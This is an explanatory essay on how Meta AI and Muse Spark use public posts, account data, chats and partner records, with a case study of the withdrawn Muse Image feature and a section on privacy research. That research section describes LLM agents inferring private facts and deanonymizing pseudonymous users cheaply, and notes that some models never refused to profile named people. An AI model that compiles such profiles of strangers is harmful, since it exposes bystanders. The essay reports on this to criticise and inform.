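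Ars Technica compared the April 2026 version, which showed the posts beside the conversation, to xAI's chatbot Grok, which draws on posts from X. On June 15 Meta went further with AI Mode, a search tab on Facebook that also runs on Muse Spark. According to TechRepublic's *Meta's New Facebook 'AI Mode' Pulls From Groups, Reels, and Posts*, AI Mode uses public content across Meta's apps to answer questions. The Next Web's *Facebook now has an AI search engine* also names Marketplace listings as a source. So Meta began using people's posts to write answers, at least on Facebook, about ten weeks after promising to.

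Meta is also testing side chats, a feature it announced in May that uses more than public posts. Someone in a group chat can tap the Meta AI icon and get an answer that only they can see, drawn from the messages the group's members wrote for each other. Meta did not say in the announcement whether the other members can tell when someone does this, or whether it keeps their messages afterwards.

If Meta AI can't answer a question, Meta shares the person's messages to the AI with "select partners", along with general information such as their region. The help page that discloses this does not name the partners.

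### Personalizing the answer

Personalization began as two features, which Meta described in January 2025. One, memory, keeps details from conversations with the assistant. Meta had started releasing it on WhatsApp and Messenger at the end of 2024. The other used information from people's accounts and worked on Facebook, Messenger and Instagram.

In Meta's example, a parent gets a suggestion for a country concert based on their home location, stored details about their family, and what Meta concluded from the reels they watched. The parent can edit the location on Facebook and delete the family details, but Meta did not mention in that post a comparable way to correct its conclusions from the reels. Someone who watched three country videos because a friend kept sending them might get the same suggestion.

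According to a Meta help page, Meta AI can remember details about a user in the Meta AI app and on meta.ai. A user can type "Remember that I'm vegan", or Meta AI can pick out a relevant detail without being asked. Either way, a "Memory updated" notice appears after the message, and tapping it opens the list of stored details. The user may have to ask explicitly for Meta AI to remember details on certain topics, which Meta does not list. If the user has linked several accounts, the assistant remembers details across all of them.

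In January 2025 Meta said that the assistant would remember details only from one-to-one chats, not group chats. One-to-one chats may still include information about other people. The retail news site RetailWire quotes an example from Zuckerberg, in which Meta AI helped him make up bedtime stories and remembered that his daughters love mermaids. The detail is harmless, but it is information about his daughters that Meta stored for his use.

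Meta AI may still refer to a deleted memory if the user has recently chatted about it, much as Fowler found in 2025.

### Does Muse Spark use account data?

Users must log in to Muse Spark with an existing Meta account, such as Facebook or Instagram. An April 2026 TechCrunch article, reposted by BusinessGhana, noted that Meta "doesn't explicitly say" that the AI will use personal information from that account. TechCrunch thought it likely, because Meta generally trains on public user data and was presenting Muse Spark as personal superintelligence. Meta's training practice is weak evidence, since a company can train on public posts without giving its assistant access to the user's account.

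TechCrunch was right about the April launch announcement, but Meta had already answered the question elsewhere, and the announcement did not withdraw that answer. In January 2025, Meta posted that Meta AI would use account information in North America. Meta's *Privacy Policy* (2025), which took effect on December 16, also lists AI features among the things Meta personalizes.

In November 2026 Meta stated on its help pages that age, gender and interests "will be used to help personalize your interactions with AI". It infers interests from people's activity across its products, including which advertisements they look at. Meta AI also uses location, which Meta gets from device settings or activity on its apps. Meta says on the same page that chats can affect advertisements "depending on your region", but it puts no such condition on the use of age, gender and interests.

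Account data shapes the answers that people get from Muse Spark, but outsiders can't tell how much of it reaches the model for a given question. Assistants commonly personalize answers by adding a few facts to the model's input. Meta AI might add one line about a home town and a taste for country music, or a long profile. Meta does not say how much it adds, either in its policy or on these help pages.

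The policy allows for a great deal more than the help page mentions. For personalization, Meta lists posts and comments, purchases, hashtags, friends and followers, the time people spend on its apps, and even whether their mouse is moving. This one list covers feeds, advertisements and AI features together, and Meta adds that the information it actually uses depends on the circumstances. It is a list of what Meta may draw on, and nobody should read it as a description of what happens each time someone asks for a recipe. (The mouse movements can help Meta distinguish people from bots.)

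In July 2026 Meta started adding information from other companies to the data Meta AI can use. eWeek's *Meta AI Expands Use of Business-Shared Data for Personalized Responses* (2026) reported that businesses were already sending Meta records of what people bought or which games they played, which Meta used to choose advertisements. Under the new rules, Meta may also use these records to personalize the Facebook feed and Meta AI's answers in the United States and several other countries. Users can switch this personalization off, but Android Authority's *Meta now wants to use your activity from other websites* points out that doing so does not stop Meta from collecting the data.

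According to eWeek, Meta also introduced features on July 24 that connect its assistant to email and calendar apps. The Muse agent, which came out in September, also uses such connections but has separate rules.

### Training the model

A model trains on trillions of tokens, which are small pieces of data such as part of a word, a patch of an image or a few milliseconds of sound. Training adjusts the numbers inside the model so that it handles such data better. Training does not store each post for later use, though language models can sometimes reproduce passages from their training data.

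In a disclosure about its training data, Meta lists public posts from Instagram and Facebook, people's interactions with its AI features, material from the public web, licensed data, and AI-generated data. The datasets may include names and other details that people posted publicly or typed into a chat. Meta says it removes identifying details from some of the data. The disclosure covers all of Meta's generative AI, so it does not show how much of Muse Spark's training data came from Instagram or Facebook.

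Interactions include images as well as text. Axios' *Meta's AI feasts on user data* (2024) reported that a photo taken with Meta's Ray-Ban glasses counts as an interaction if the wearer uses it in a question to the AI. Meta also said at the time that it would not use deleted chats or deleted public posts for future training, but this doesn't affect models that have already been trained.

Meta stated in *Bringing Generative AI Experiences to People in Europe* that it does not train its AIs on the content of private messages with friends and family. The December 2025 policy is consistent with this. Its section on developing AI lists public content, interactions with Meta's AI features, and information from partners and other third parties, but not private messages.

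Elsewhere, the policy lists messages among the data that Meta may use to provide and improve its products, including its AI features. This probably covers side chats, where Meta AI has to read a group's messages to answer. Reading a message to answer a question is different from training on it. But if somebody pastes a friend's private message into a chat with Meta AI, the text becomes part of an interaction, which the policy allows Meta to train on, and the friend may never find out.

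People can end up in the training data without using Meta's apps. According to a copy of the form that people in some regions can use to object to AI training, Meta may still process information about someone who objects, for instance if they appear in a photo that another person shares publicly.

Outsiders disagree about whether Meta will train AI on the records that other businesses send it. Android Authority concluded in June 2026 that Meta can and will, because Meta says it uses this data to improve its services and Meta AI is one of them. eWeek noted that Meta's announcement does not mention training, and that personalizing a response is a separate use. The December policy partly supports Android Authority. It lists "information from partners, vendors and third parties" among the data for developing AI, and Meta uses nearly the same phrase for a category that includes purchases and visits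 to websites. But that category also includes licensed videos and academic papers, which are much more obvious training material. The policy's wording is broad enough to let Meta train on people's purchases, but neither article gives evidence that it does.

### From chats to feeds and advertisements

Meta (2025) announced in October that it would use people's chats with Meta AI to help choose the recommendations, posts and advertisements they see, and it put the change into effect on December 16. In its example, a person chats with Meta AI about hiking, and Meta concludes that they are interested in hiking, as it would if they had liked a page about it. The person may then see recommendations for hiking groups, friends' posts about trails and advertisements for boots.

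Meta can use a chat to target a bootmaker's advertisement without showing the bootmaker the chat. Advertisers tell Meta what audience they want to reach, and Meta matches the advertisement to people who might be interested. This lets Meta earn money from a conversation and still say that it never sells anyone's information.

Meta offered no opt-out from the change, though people can still adjust their ad preferences. The change covers one-to-one conversations with Meta AI in WhatsApp and Messenger, according to TechYes' *Meta ai chats personalized advertising*. Meta said it would not change how it treats encrypted conversations.

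The rules do not apply everywhere or to everyone. Meta introduced the change in "most regions". In Japan, a government working group reviewed how four large companies handle user data. The Japanese news report *Meta AIとの会話を広告に使用* (日本時事新聞, 2026) says the group found that Meta uses conversations with Meta AI for advertising when the user is 18 or older.

Meta says it does not show people advertisements based on what they tell Meta AI about seven topics:

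- religious views
- sexual orientation
- political views
- health
- racial or ethnic origin
- philosophical beliefs
- trade union membership

This promise covers only ads. Under the policy, Meta may still use such information to personalize feeds and its AI features. Somebody who tells Meta AI about their depression might then see more videos about depression. If they watch those videos, Meta records that too, and it uses viewing history to help choose ads. Meta may well apply the exclusion to that viewing history, but it did not say so in the announcement.

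It is also hard to tell where a topic ends. A question about insulin is clearly about health, but one about running shoes for bad knees could count as health or shopping, and a shoe company would benefit if it counted as shopping. Debt, divorce and trouble at work are not on the list, though many people would be more embarrassed to reveal their debts than their trade union membership.

PPC Land (2025) listed details that Meta had not disclosed about the system, including how much weight a chat gets compared with a like or a post, how long Meta keeps conversations for this purpose, and whether some kinds of interaction count for more than others. Meta says only, in its policy, that it decides how long to keep information "on a case-by-case basis".

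### The privacy policy of December 16, 2025

The policy that took effect on the same day defines an interaction broadly, to include the questions, messages and pictures someone sends the AI, its replies, the actions they ask it to take, and any feedback they give on its answers. Recordings of voice conversations stay in the user's history only temporarily, but the transcripts remain. Most processing is automatic, though Meta says it also uses manual review in some cases.

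Meta also collects what people tell the AI about others. In a copy of the policy captured by ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks companies' terms, this appears in a list of examples that readers must click to open. Meta already collected information about a person from other people's activity, such as tagging that person in a photo. The list now includes giving the AI information about someone, including messages and content that person had shared with the user.

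People can link their Facebook, Instagram and other Meta profiles in Accounts Center. If they do, Meta can use a chat on one app to choose posts and advertisements on another. Meta leaves WhatsApp out unless the user adds it.

Meta describes linking profiles as the user's choice, but many people probably made that choice without thinking about AI. Meta says people may have linked their profiles when they created a new one, or before they shared a story from one app to another. Meta is now gradually turning Accounts Center into a "Meta Account", which starts with the profiles people had already linked. According to Meta's *How we use your information across your profiles*, when somebody removes a profile, Meta stops combining new information within seven days, but what it has already combined stays combined.

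Naidu (2025) compared Facebook's old and new policies in *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads*, written for Open Terms Archive, a project that records changes in companies' terms. Some changes got much less attention than the one about advertising. Meta may use interactions with its AI to personalize advertisements on Meta Audience Network, which places them in other companies' apps, and it may share interactions with others, including law enforcement. Meta also removed a clarification that it would not give third parties identifying information, such as a username, unless the user had included it in a message to the AI. Naidu (2025) found nearly the same changes for Instagram in *Instagram begins use of AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads*.

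Naidu's comparison needs two corrections. Naidu writes that Meta will use posts, comments and audio to develop its AI, but the policy limits this to public ones. Naidu also reports that the policy no longer details what Meta uses to choose advertisements. In the ConductAtlas copy, an expandable section still lists this information, including interactions with AI, profile information and the interests of a person's friends. Meta probably moved the list, and a tool that captures only visible text would have missed it. Meta may also have moved the clarification about usernames rather than removed it.

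### Revisions in 2026

Meta revised the policy again, effective July 23, 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026). Most of the edits are to spelling and wording. Meta also added references to "agentic" AI, meaning AI that carries out tasks, and a subsection on how it personalizes its AI features. It kept the sentence that allows it to use sensitive information for personalization but not for advertisements.

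In December, Meta's list of data for personalization included "metadata about content". The July version has "metadata about content and messages", according to ConductAtlas's side-by-side comparison. Metadata is information about a message, such as its type or when it was sent. Meta may therefore now use the timing of people's messages to personalize their feeds, their advertisements and Meta AI. The list does not include the text of the messages.

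When ConductAtlas checked again on August 7, the only addition was a notice for residents of the United States.

### A gift for a friend

Suppose Ana, who is in the United States, asks the Meta AI app for a birthday present for her friend Ben. She writes that he took up pottery after his divorce and that she wants to spend up to $50. She uses shopping mode and has not turned on Incognito Mode. The table shows what could happen to her request. "Documented" means that Meta describes the practice in a policy, help page or announcement, which does not prove that it happens every time.

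| Step | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| **While Meta AI answers** | | |
| It reads everything Ana wrote, including the part about Ben | Documented | The policy counts the whole prompt as an interaction |
| It considers her location, age, gender and interests | Documented | Current help pages |
| It checks details stored from her earlier chats | Documented | Memory |
| It uses records of what she bought on other websites | Documented | Since July 2026, unless she has switched this off |
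| It searches nearby Marketplace listings and public content from brands or creators | Documented | Available in shopping mode if she asks for it |
| It checks which creators she follows | Undisclosed | Meta's wording is ambiguous |
| It looks up Ben's profile or posts | Undisclosed | The policy allows personalization based on friends, but Meta gives no example like this |
| It passes her messages to a partner company | Documented | Only if Meta AI can't answer |
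| **Afterwards** | | |
| Meta collects the question, the reply and any feedback | Documented | The policy's definition of an interaction |
| Meta AI remembers that Ana has a friend who makes pottery | Documented as possible | It can save relevant details automatically |
| Meta uses the chat to improve its AI | Documented | Policy and help pages |
| Meta trains its models on her purchases from other websites | Inferred by outsiders | Android Authority |
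| Ana sees pottery videos and advertisements for clay | Documented as possible | Same process as in the hiking example |
| Meta analyzes her query patterns and how deeply she engages | Inferred by outsiders | PPC Land |
| Meta uses the divorce to choose advertisements | Undisclosed | Divorce is not one of the seven excluded topics |
| Meta connects what she wrote with Ben's account | Undisclosed | The policy allows it to collect information about him this way |
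| Meta deletes the chat from its advertising systems after a set time | Undisclosed | No fixed period in the policy |

Most steps before the answer are documented. The gaps are mainly in what happens afterwards, and they concern Ben at least as much as Ana.

Ana was buying a present and isn't interested in pottery herself. A good system would detect this and leave her feed alone, but Meta's hiking example includes no such check, and Bogen's experience with the baby bottles suggests that the assistant can get this wrong. Ana would then see advertisements for clay for a few weeks.

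This could be more serious for Ben. He may have told only a few friends about the divorce, and now Meta has it in writing. To connect it with his account, Meta would have to work out which Ben Ana meant, and her list of friends would make that fairly easy. Meta has not said whether it tries to. Even if it doesn't, Meta AI may keep a note about him among Ana's memories, which she can read and delete but he can't.

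## Whether public posts are fair material for AI answers

Unlike the news of Ben's divorce, the posts that Meta AI shows to strangers are public, and the simplest defense of using them is that anyone could already see them. This defense has three premises:

1. The owner of the account chose to let anyone view the post.
2. Anyone who may view a post may also use it.
3. An AI assistant only does faster what a patient person could do by hand.

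The first premise is about the account's owner, but many photos show other people. A wedding guest has no say in whether the photographer's account is public, and a child is even less able to object. *Meta's Muse Image Faces Backlash Over Instagram Consent* (Ticong, 2026) reported that Meta kept the accounts of under-18s out of its new picture tool in July but did not explain what would happen to images of children in adults' public posts.

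People with public accounts aren't necessarily addressing the public. Ars Technica's *Women sue the men who used their Instagram feeds* (2026) describes an Arizona woman, called MG in the lawsuit, who posted pictures of matcha and Pilates. She said she used Instagram as most people did in its early days, to share her life with those closest to her. She and other women are suing the men who used their feeds to create AI porn influencers.

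The second premise is too strong. Nobody does wrong by reading a public post, but that doesn't settle what else they may do with it. Similarly, people at the next table in a café can hear a conversation without being entitled to record it and put it on the radio.

Some people who rely on the third premise still don't think it settles the question. *Web-Browsing LLMs Can Access Social Media Profiles and Infer User Demographics* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI models could work out people's age, gender, politics and social class from their usernames on X. The paper defends the ethics of the study partly on the ground that the researchers only inspected material "already visible to anyone". Yet it also recommends that AI companies restrict this ability in public products and keep it for verified researchers. Both positions are reasonable if it matters who uses the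 posts and for what, but that would mean visibility alone can't determine whether a use is fair.

### Contextual integrity

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum proposed a better test in a 2004 law review article, *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*. The usual theories of privacy mostly protected secrets and private spaces, and she wanted to explain why people also object to surveillance in public places and to companies that compile records anyone could look up. She argued that every setting has norms about what is appropriate to reveal and who may pass it on. Patients, for example, tell doctors about their bodies and expect them not to tell employers. Under her test, a flow of information that breaks these norms violates privacy, even if the information was never secret.

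In her 2010 book *Privacy in Context*, Nissenbaum described such a flow by five features:

- who sends the information
- who receives it
- whom it is about
- what kind of information it is
- the terms on which it passes, such as in confidence or in exchange for something

When a new technology changes one of these, there is reason to review the practice. Nissenbaum presumes in favor of the existing norms, but a company can overcome that presumption by showing that the new practice better serves the people and purposes of the setting. On this view, Meta may use a post in a new way if it has a better reason than the post's visibility.

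Suppose somebody asks Meta AI about a neighborhood and sees a local's public post praising a bakery, with her name attached. This use seems fair because she wrote the post for anyone to read, and little has changed except how a potential customer found it.

Using a woman's public post about a bakery in an AI answer is less fair if the post is really about her than if it reviews the bakery. "Here every Tuesday after dropping off the kids" is harmless when read by followers who mostly know her, but a stranger who asked about that street would learn where to find her and when. A program that matches posts to places could easily pick either kind of post, since both mention the bakery. Meta could reduce the problem by favoring reviews over posts about daily life, but whether it does is unknown.

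Shopping mode raises a different problem when it shows a creator's outfit. People who post clothes for a living want shoppers to see their outfits, but they usually get something in return, such as new followers, a fee from a brand or a commission on sales. If Meta AI shows the outfit and then suggests a similar jacket from another seller, the creator has supplied the idea and may get nothing for it.

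That complaint is more about pay than privacy. It would also be about privacy if it came from a woman with 200 followers who had posted a picture of herself before a party, because she wasn't advertising anything. Meta's phrase "creators and communities" is vague enough to include her.

One weakness of Nissenbaum's approach is that people on the same app can follow different norms. MG and a professional influencer may both have public accounts, and software can't determine from that setting alone which of them would be happy to appear in a stranger's search. Meta could ask them, which is roughly what the critics want.

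### A stranger's face: Muse Image in July 2026

Meta released its picture generator, Muse Image, on July 7, 2026. One feature let people type @ and a public Instagram account's username in Meta AI to get a picture based on that account's photos. According to Ticong, users could put a person from the posts into an invented scene and combine several references, for instance to show that person in a particular outfit. Users didn't have to follow the account, and the Identity Theft Resource Center's *The Weekly Breach Breakdown* (2026) pointed out that they needed only the username.

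Meta turned the feature on for all adults with public accounts and left them to opt out. MacRumors' *Meta's New AI Image Tool Can Use Your Public Instagram Photos* (2026) explained how to turn it off using two switches in the "Sharing and Reuse" menu, one for posts and one for reels. Some people could not find the switches yet because Meta was still rolling them out. Turning them off stopped people from making new pictures but did not delete the ones they had already made.

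Account owners also had no way of knowing that somebody had used their photos. Instagram notifies them when another public account reuses their content in a remix or a sticker, but a Meta support page quoted in Thurrott's *Meta's New AI Image Generator Can Use Public Instagram Photos* reads, "You will not be notified about content created using AI features at Meta." The lack of notice also weakened the opt-out, since few people look for a setting to stop something they haven't heard of.

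Thorin Klosowski of the Electronic Frontier Foundation wanted this new use of old photos to be opt-in, the Washington Examiner reported. Public Citizen's *Meta AI Image Generation Feature Is an Egregious Invasion of User Privacy* added that people had to work through several layers of settings to opt out. J.B. Branch, also of Public Citizen, told reporters that Meta had chosen "the creepiest possible path", according to Axios' *Meta's new AI image maker draws fire over consent* (2026).

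Hollywood also objected. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA demanded a "clear and conspicuous" opt-in, and Creative Artists Agency, which represents many film stars, said artists should be able to track misuse and prevent false endorsements. Ticong noted that small businesses face the same risk, because a made-up picture could suggest that the owner had endorsed a product or attended an event.

Meta at first defended the feature, with a spokesperson saying that it had "strong controls and safety guardrails", that Meta had left out private accounts and those of minors, and that adults could easily opt out. Meta withdrew the feature on July 10, a little over three days after announcing it. In a note added to *Introducing Muse Image* (2026), the company said it had intended to offer a useful creative tool and give people control over whether others could reference their public content, but that the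 feature had "missed the mark". It also removed the passage about the feature from the announcement. Reuters reported the same explanation in *Meta scraps AI image feature days after launch following privacy backlash* (Bueno Rebolledo and Dey).

The explanation leaves out the main complaint, which was that although people had some control, Meta had set it to "yes" for them and did not tell them when it mattered. Meta also did not say in the note whether it now thought such a feature should be opt-in, or what would happen to the pictures people had already made. Kaspersky's *Meta briefly let its AI train on Instagram posts… before backpedaling* (2026) warned that the feature could come back in another form.

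Generated pictures are the easiest of the three cases to judge by Nissenbaum's test. A beach photo of someone records something that happened, while a generated picture can show the same person somewhere they have never been, at a stranger's request. The sender, the type of information and the terms of sharing are all different. Posting a photo publicly doesn't suggest agreement to being shown in generated pictures, so Klosowski is right that Meta should have asked first.

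Editing photos of other people used to take some skill, and photo editors didn't come with a searchable supply of faces, though Meta's defenders could argue that people have done it for decades. The withdrawal was also limited. Muse Image still accepts photos that users upload, and Meta did not explain in its announcement how it checks whose photos they are, so somebody who wanted to make a picture of a stranger could try uploading a screenshot.

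### Reference and training

Some reports said that Meta had trained its AI on people's Instagram photos through this feature. The computer security company Kaspersky said so in its headline, although its article also says that the tool used accounts "as a reference". *Meta's Muse image rollout shows why transparency matters in AI* (2026), by the law firm CMS, also described the concern as one about training.

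When a user mentioned an account, Meta AI gave Muse Image some of that account's photos as references, along with the request. This is closer to retrieval than to training, because the model does not change. Meta's *Introducing Muse Image and Muse Video* (2026) lists composing a picture from several references among the model's strengths.

Meta separately trains image models on public photos. Futurism's *Emu-tional Damage* reported in 2023 that Meta had trained Emu, an earlier image generator, on 1.1 billion photos from Instagram and Facebook. *How to stop Meta tracking you through Instagram*, from the British consumer group Which?, lists opting out of AI training as its own step.

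The confusion matters because using a photo as a reference and training on it have different remedies. Withdrawing the feature stopped people from calling up a stranger's photos by username, but it did not remove anyone's photos from Meta's training data. Someone who read only the headlines might think Meta had stopped training on Instagram posts in July 2026. The harms also differ, because a reference picture can humiliate a recognizable person within hours, while one training photo among a billion usually has little visible effect on what a model produces.

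### What many posts reveal together

A person can be careful about every post and still reveal a lot. She might mention a pottery class on Tuesdays, complain about the bus that stops outside her flat, and post the view from her window. A reader might be able to work out her address from all three posts together, though not from any one of them.

*Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) was an early test of how well language models could infer attributes such as location, income and sex from the text of real Reddit profiles. The best model's first guess was right up to 85% of the time, and its top three guesses included the right answer up to 95% of the time. People doing the same work cost about 100 times as much and took 240 times as long. The models tested are now several generations old, and the researchers had to supply the text.

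In the 2025 study of X accounts, Alizadeh and colleagues gave the models only a username and left them to find the posts. The researchers created 48 fake accounts, 21 of which X suspended, and also used the accounts of 1,384 survey respondents who had shared their usernames. They reported moderate to high accuracy. GPT-4o and two other models never refused to look somebody up. The fake accounts had little activity, so the models guessed gender and politics from names and profile pictures, which biased the guesses. People who post very little may therefore still be profiled, and their profiles may be less accurate.

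In *What Your Posts Reveal*, Peng, Huang and colleagues (2026) added images and examined how much private information a reader can learn only by combining posts. They first studied 318 real accounts on Instagram and Rednote, a Chinese social network, to see how people reveal such information. They then used an AI model to invent 50 people, each with ten posts containing clues to about 16 private facts. The posts stated only 8% of these facts openly. A reader would have to connect clues from several posts to work out another 63.4%.

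Their system, Argus, skims all the posts, forms a hypothesis, such as where the person lives, and checks it with map searches, web searches and software that reads text in photos. If the evidence is too weak, it keeps the hypothesis open until another post supports or contradicts it. Argus found 71% of the facts at some level of detail, or about 11 per person, while a model that read only the text found 34%.

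Since a street address reveals more than a city, Peng and colleagues also calculated a privacy exposure score:

PES = Σ(g × s) / Σs

For each fact, g ranges from 0 for a wrong guess to 1 for a correct and fully specific one, and s ranges from 1 to 5 according to how sensitive the fact is for that person. Suppose somebody's posts reveal a home address (s = 5) and a favorite sport (s = 1). A program that finds only the sport scores 1/6, or 0.17, while one that finds only the exact address scores 5/6, or 0.83. Argus scored 0.55, and the best competing system scored 0.44.

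These numbers don't measure how often real people unintentionally reveal private facts on Instagram, because the researchers planted the clues. Sixteen private facts in ten posts is probably more than most people reveal, but many real accounts have hundreds of posts.

*GraphProfiler* (Khan, He and colleagues, 2026) presents a profiling system that traces each guess about a user back to the posts behind it. Removing those posts reduced the system's success much more than removing the same number of randomly chosen posts. People could therefore make themselves harder to profile by editing or deleting a few posts, but they would probably have to run a profiler on their own account to find out which ones.

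People who post under a pseudonym face an added risk, because AI can sometimes identify them from their posts. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) studied 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked their LinkedIn profiles. They turned each user's comments into a short description, removed names and other direct identifiers, and asked an AI agent to search the web for the person. The agent correctly identified 226 people (67%) and misidentified 25, at a cost of $1 to $4 each. It did worse on two smaller groups of Reddit users, identifying between 25% and 52% of them.

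The Hacker News users had not tried to hide, so they were probably easier to find than people who had. But the agent also identified 9 of 33 scientists, as far as the researchers could verify by hand, from published interviews that Anthropic had partly redacted to protect their identities.

Lermen and colleagues point out that a skilled investigator would notice the same clues. Pseudonyms worked because following up the clues took too much effort, a protection they call practical obscurity. The third premise fails because some people will pay $4 and wait a few minutes to identify a neighbor who annoyed them online, though hardly anyone would do it if it took an expert several hours.

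Profiling also affects people who never posted anything. A position paper on AI and privacy, *Position* (2025), treats inference about bystanders as a separate threat from models leaking their training data. It describes a trend in April 2025 in which people gave ChatGPT photos of dimly lit bars and street corners, and ChatGPT often identified the locations correctly.

None of these researchers tested Meta AI. When Meta launched Muse Spark, it did not say whether the assistant would refuse to compile a profile of a named stranger. Promising that refusal would be more useful than repeating that the posts are public. A reliable refusal would prevent much of the harm outsiders could do through the assistant, though people could still copy public posts into another model.

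### Search engines and Grok

Web search is Meta's best precedent. Search engines have copied and indexed public pages since the 1990s without asking each author. They show a short extract and a link, and website owners can ask to be left out by adding a small file to their site. Most people who publish on the web accept this opt-out system because it brings them readers. Critics who want consent before every new use of public content would have to explain why search was acceptable.

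The precedent of search results supports showing a local's post beside the conversation, where a user can open it and see who wrote it. The precedent is weaker when the assistant puts the post's content into its own answer, because the user no longer needs to open the post. It doesn't support Muse Image, which, unlike a search result, can show people doing things they never did. Instagram users also have less control than website owners. They can make their whole account private, but a café or freelance photographer would lose customers by doing so.

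The closest commercial comparison is Grok's use of posts on X, which Ars Technica mentioned when Muse Spark launched. Alizadeh and colleagues note that X's terms also allow xAI to train Grok on public posts. They add that the opt-out X introduced in July 2024 doesn't cover data it had already collected and processed.

Meta's use of public posts in April was therefore not unusual for its industry. This is a weak defense, because two companies can both do something their users dislike. People also use the two networks differently. Most people who post on X expect strangers to read and argue with them, while many people on Instagram are more like MG. By Nissenbaum's test, the same feature could be fine on X and objectionable on Instagram.

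### Credit for creators

Meta could also argue that creators gain from the arrangement. An assistant that shows a potter's video to someone looking for a vase may bring the potter a customer. When Meta promised in April to credit creators, it did not say whether that meant a name, a link or a share of revenue.

It is unclear whether that credit has appeared. Meta did not mention it in the May 12 update, though it did say that Meta AI could now bring up recommendations from Reels during a spoken conversation. Credit matters even more in Facebook's AI Mode, which writes its answers from public posts.

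Even a proper link may bring creators few visitors if the answer already contains what the user wanted. Meta could settle this by publishing how often people open the posts linked in its answers. If they rarely do, a creator whose income depends on views might reasonably ask for payment.

Credit matters much less to people who don't post for a living. It would not have helped anyone whose face a stranger used in Muse Image. A woman who posts about going to a bakery every Tuesday would be safer if Meta AI left out her name, and safer still if it didn't use her post at all.

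## Whether users know what they share and can refuse

Someone who posts a photo on a public account at least knows that strangers can see it. People who type a question to Meta AI may have no clear idea who will see it or what Meta will do with it, but Meta proceeds as if they had agreed.

For an AI assistant, informed consent would mean that people know how the company uses their data, can refuse a use, and can keep the service after refusing. The last requirement should cover only uses that the service can do without, since a local weather forecast requires the user's location. Meta AI can find Ana a present for Ben without using the conversation to influence her advertisements, so she should be able to refuse that use and still get suggestions.

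Meta can meet one of these requirements and fail another. About ten weeks before it began using chats for advertising in December 2025, Meta started telling users through notifications and emails. People who read them knew about the change but had no way to opt out. A few months earlier, people using the Meta AI app could easily have said no but seemed not to know that there was anything to refuse.

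### The Discover feed

In 2025 the app included Discover, a public feed of users' conversations with the assistant. Some contained medical information, worries about work or calendar reminders, according to the Mozilla Foundation's *Meta* (2025), a petition from the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser. Many people seemed to have shared their conversations by accident. Stuff (2025) described a man who added "keep this private" to his posts, apparently after he realized they were public.

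A Meta spokesperson told Gizmodo, for its article *PSA*, that the app shared a conversation only if the user tapped a "share" button at the top of the screen. Another button, "post", sent the conversation to Discover. The spokesperson did not respond when Gizmodo asked why so many people had apparently posted by mistake.

Meta's defense depends on everybody having understood the buttons. On most phones, a share button opens a menu where the user picks a friend or another app, so somebody who wanted to send a recipe to their sister had good reason to tap Meta's. Rachel Tobac, a security expert quoted by Stuff, said people have a settled idea of how chatbots work and "do not expect their AI chatbot prompts to show up" in a social feed.

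More than 10,000 people signed a Mozilla Foundation petition calling on Meta to mark public chats clearly, explain sharing better, use the phone's standard share menu, and notify people who had already posted. Another Mozilla petition demanded that Meta shut the feed down until it had real protections and disclose how many people had unknowingly shared private information.

Meta contacted the foundation and briefly showed people a mandatory warning before they posted. If far fewer people posted their chats while the warning was up, many of the earlier posts were probably mistakes. The drop would overstate the confusion a little, since a warning also deters some people who understood the button. Meta should have the posting numbers, and they would be much better evidence of confusion than a petition, which counts people who object.

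The feed no longer works this way. By August 2026, Meta stated on a help page that "prompts with Meta AI are visible only to you". People can still post "vibes", which are public AI-generated videos. A public video feed is much easier to understand, because people already know that others can see the videos they post.

On another help page, Meta still explains what happens to a voice recording "if you post your prompt with your voice". This sentence is probably outdated, but a careful user who read both pages would not know which to believe.

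### A chatbot with followers

Using the Meta AI app still makes some things public. Meta requires new users to create a username, which anyone can see, but first and last names are optional. The profile, which other users can search for, also shows the person's picture, bio, followers and the accounts they follow. According to Meta's *How your profile and content are shared*, the same profile appears in the Vibes app and on both products' websites, along with any comments the person leaves on other people's videos.

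None of this reveals what somebody asked the assistant. Most people would not mind others knowing they have the app, and those who would can choose a username their friends won't recognize. But Tobac's point applies here too, because few people who download a chatbot to ask about a rash expect other users to be able to follow them.

Under some settings, following someone also lets them create images and videos that include you. Meta describes following as a way to find a profile's content more easily. At the bottom of the same page, it explains that if you unfollow someone, they can no longer create new images or videos that include you, unless you have allowed everyone to do so. A user who follows someone just to see their videos has not knowingly agreed to this use of their likeness.

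### Side chats and the rest of the group

According to Meta's *Privacy Matters* (2023), Meta AI could read messages and replies in a group chat only if they called on it by name. Members could follow this rule without opening a settings menu, and everyone could see when somebody called on the assistant.

The side chats that Meta began testing in May 2026 don't follow that rule, because the assistant has to read messages that nobody addressed to it. Meta had presented the 2023 rule as a description of how the assistant worked at the time, so this did not break a promise. But someone who learned the rule in 2023 and hasn't checked since would now be wrong about what the assistant reads in their group chats.

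WABetaInfo's *WhatsApp is testing a private Side Chat feature with Meta AI* describes the WhatsApp version, which a very small number of users received in June. A member swipes left on the conversation and chooses "Ask privately", which opens a separate dark panel. There they can ask Meta AI to summarize recent messages, explain something they didn't understand or help write a reply, while the conversation continues as before.

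Quartz (2026) reported that the other members of the group will not see these exchanges. Republic World's *Meta Launches Incognito Chat, Side Chat Coming Soon* presents this as a benefit, since a user can get help during a conversation without the other person "ever knowing". None of these reports mentions notifying the rest of the group, so the other members apparently are not told.

With the older method, somebody types @Meta AI in a WhatsApp group, and everyone sees the question and the answer. But that exchange is not end-to-end encrypted, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) points out that Meta may use it to train AI. Meta promises that it cannot read the messages in a WhatsApp side chat and that it keeps nothing afterwards, but the group knows less about what its members are doing.

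A member who opens a side chat may be doing nothing wrong. People have long shown puzzling text messages to a sister, say, and asked what the sender meant. If the side chat really leaves no record, it is more private than asking a sister. It is certainly better than pasting the message into an ordinary Meta AI chat, which Meta can keep and learn from.

The objection is stronger for group chats outside WhatsApp. Meta's May 12 announcement covered side chats in "any group chat" and did not mention special protection. A day later, Meta promised a protected version for WhatsApp in *Introducing a Completely Private Way to Chat With AI*. People in an Instagram or Messenger group can't tell from either announcement whether their messages would get the same protection.

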